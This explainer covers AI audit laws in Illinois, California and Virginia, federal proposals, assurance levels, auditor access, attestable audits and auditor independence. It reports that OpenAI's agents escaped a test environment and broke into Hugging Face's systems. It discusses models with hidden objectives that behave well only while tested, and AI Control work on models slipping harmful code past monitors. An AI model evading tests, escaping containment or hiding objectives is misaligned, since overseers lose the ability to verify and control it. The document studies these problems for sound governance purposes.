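California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their proposed metrics and methods, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which may persuade some developers to pay for an audit voluntarily.

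The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to the law's official summary, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines covered audits as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias would not normally need to register. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

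Virginia only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, what it would cost and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. If the commission favours such a framework, it must also consider licensing.

| | Illinois | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
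| Who is audited | Large frontier developers | Nobody has to be | Nobody |
| Against what | The Act's Section 10 and the developer's own framework | SB 813 calls for criteria for auditors, not for AI models | The commission must review existing standards |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 grants none | Not among the listed topics |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Criteria for verification bodies; a register of auditors | A report to legislators |
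| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 | Report due 1 November 2026 |

Illinois's audits may begin on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and a year before California must open its register. Developers may therefore choose their first auditors before either is available.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees, a stronger check on auditors than Illinois requires.

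In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards under which a developer's duties, including independent audits and incident reports, increase with its size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. In late November, federal audit requirements were still only proposals.

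If Congress overrides state laws before 2028, Illinois's audits may never take place. Even without an override, Illinois lets developers comply through a federal regime instead, if the federal requirements, including those for outside audits, are at least substantially equivalent to its own.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit might involve a week of reading a company's documents or a year of examining its models, computers and decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit justifies.

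| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
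| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can currently rule out that a determined developer has deceived them. An AAL-1 report may still be useful for finding careless mistakes, such as the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's software, which nobody had tried to hide.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. A model can cause harm before its release, for example if somebody steals the weights or staff use it internally with too few controls, and tests of the public version would not reveal either danger. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Developers adjust their models and the surrounding software so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Parts of an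 annual report of the kind Illinois requires would be out of date for most of the year, though the report could still describe things that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. The paper's scale would still make audits easier to criticise. The Illinois law does not require a particular level, so two companies could publish equally favourable reports based on very different amounts of evidence.

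### How much access, data and computing power?

An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 shows how little access outsiders may get. The company's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

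California's incident-reporting duty did not apply to the break-in, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a similar definition, so a similar break-in might not have to be reported there either.

Developers resist giving deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues studied whether auditors could make do with more data or computing power instead. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied three resources:

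- *ℓ*, the level of access, from the model's final output inward through its hidden layers, where it does its intermediate calculations
- *n*, the number of queries the auditor may send
- *p*, the size of the probe, which stands for computing power

For each combination, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) is the best performance that any of the probe designs achieved. Combinations with equal performance form a level curve. If 20 queries with deep access work as well as 100 queries with outputs alone, both lie on the same curve, and an auditor could make up for having less access by running more queries.

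| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer the auditor could see; more data and computing power helped modestly |

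The first result is what statistics would predict. If an auditor checks a yes-or-no decision on 50 people from each of two groups, and the model approves about half of them, the measured gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 5,000 people per group, the margin drops to about 2 points. Access to the model's hidden layers doesn't change either margin. Employers in New York could therefore get a much better bias audit from a larger set of complete applicant records, without the vendor revealing how its software works.

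Deeper access sometimes did not improve the probes' performance on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, but more computing power still helped.

A regulator can't use these results to decide how much access to demand from a frontier developer. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, and most of the audited models were tiny. The researchers also needed the right answers to train the probes, and a real auditor lacks them. They did not vary access to documents, logs or staff, which an auditor needs to check whether a company followed its framework. The study does show that regulators should choose the resources to fit the question, and that they can keep negotiating if a company refuses to open its model.

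### Proving which test ran on which model

In the second of these tasks, the auditor cannot be sure that the reported answers came from the model under audit. Attestable audits use protected hardware to address this doubt, and the developer doesn't have to hand over its model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a working prototype built with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

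The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter while it runs. In outline, an audit works like this:

1. The developer sends the encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the model, the questions and the program that runs the test.
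3. The program runs the test. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the model's weights.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that ties the result to those hashes.

If the developer later changes a single weight, the model's hash will no longer match. A customer could in principle check that the model answering their questions is the one that passed, provided the developer also runs its public service in sealed hardware. This would fix a weakness of many AI audits, which don't make clear which version of the model they covered.

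The certificate proves only that a stated test ran on a stated model and produced a stated result. The test may still be too easy, or the developer may have trained an unsafe model to pass it. The same weights can also behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters. Anyone relying on the certificate also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Testing the largest models this way takes more engineering than testing a small one.

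### What testing behaviour cannot verify

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even a perfectly run test of a model's outputs cannot establish that the model has no hidden objective.

A model with a hidden objective that recognises when it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, giving the same answers as a model with no hidden objective. Auditors therefore can't confirm from the answers that a model has no hidden objective, just as they can't confirm from an agent's own log that nothing is missing from it. Asking more questions doesn't help if the model recognises those as tests too.

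Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they compared the access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the access that outside evaluators normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They judged that evaluators cannot close the gap for SB 53 with tools now in wide use.

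| Claim | Is testing behaviour enough? |
|---|---|
| The model's bias or error rate stays within a stated limit | Yes |
| The model has a certain ability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive | No |

Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to examine the model's internals, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in the hidden layers. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are impressive, but the probes would be hard to use where deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one flag in 11 would be correct. Seth and Sankarapu accept that research on models' internals is not mature enough to close the gap. The weaker results on unfamiliar lies in Goyal and colleagues' experiment also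 suggest this.

A test that cannot prove a claim can still make it more likely. Suppose one model in ten had a hidden objective and tests exposed 60% of those. After a clean test, the chance of a hidden objective would fall from 10% to about 4%. But nobody knows the detection rate for real models. Researchers can estimate it by training models to have hidden objectives and asking a separate team to find them, but an objective that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one.

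The laws also require less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. SB 53 and the Illinois Act require a developer to follow its framework and describe its assessments truthfully. They don't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. An auditor can use test records, dates and approvals to check whether a company ran the tests it promised before release. Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 depends on their judgement about what evidence the law implicitly assumes. Their warning still matters because readers may take "the company complied with its safety framework" to mean "the model is safe".

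A developer can also claim that its safeguards would stop a model even if the model were hostile. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed in *AI Control* that a model might be trying to slip harmful code past its users, and tested whether safeguards such as monitoring by a weaker, trusted model would catch it. A team of testers can try to disprove the developer's claim by playing the hostile model's part. This avoids having to determine the model's intentions, but it works only if the testers find the tricks that a capable model would find, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as models improve.

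### Independent auditors are scarce

The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend further safeguards: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official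 summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Stricter rules reduce the already small pool of auditors. Seth and Sankarapu name four organisations as the core of outside testing at frontier developers: the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Many of these people work at the developers or used to, so a long waiting period could exclude some of the best-qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia, in which an accountancy firm might examine a company's controls while specialists test its models.

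Some proposals would instead place evaluators inside the companies. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. The two groups could check each other if the embedded evaluators were free to tell the outside auditors what to look for.

### How far the comparison with financial auditing goes

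Supporters of these laws often point to accountancy. The Transparency Coalition notes that big accountancy firms stake their reputation on the accounts they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. Yet the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from signing. The United States responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation, but Illinois has not created one.

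Financial auditing does show that companies can give outsiders sensitive information without publishing it. In other respects the comparison is weaker:

- **Common criteria.** Accountants judge companies in one country largely by the same accounting rules. In Illinois, much of the standard is a framework that each developer writes for itself, so a strict company may report more deviations than a lax one. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were written for financial accounts.
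- **Outside records.** An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance. The records of a developer's safety tests usually come from the developer alone.
- **Stability.** The accounts for a past year rarely change, whereas a developer may replace a model before the auditor has finished the report.
- **Measurement.** Cash is fairly easy to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A ledger also cannot behave differently because an auditor is reading it.
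- **Consequences.** Investors can sell their shares after a bad audit and may be able to sue. The Illinois Act gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

Accountants have long struggled with an "expectation gap", the difference between what an audit can establish and what readers think it establishes. Auditors offer only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material errors, but many people assume a clean audit means there was no fraud. The gap could be wider for AI audits, because readers know even less about what the auditor was able to test. The first Illinois reports could narrow it by listing, next to the verdict, the models the auditor never ran, the records the company withheld and the claims that no available test could settle.
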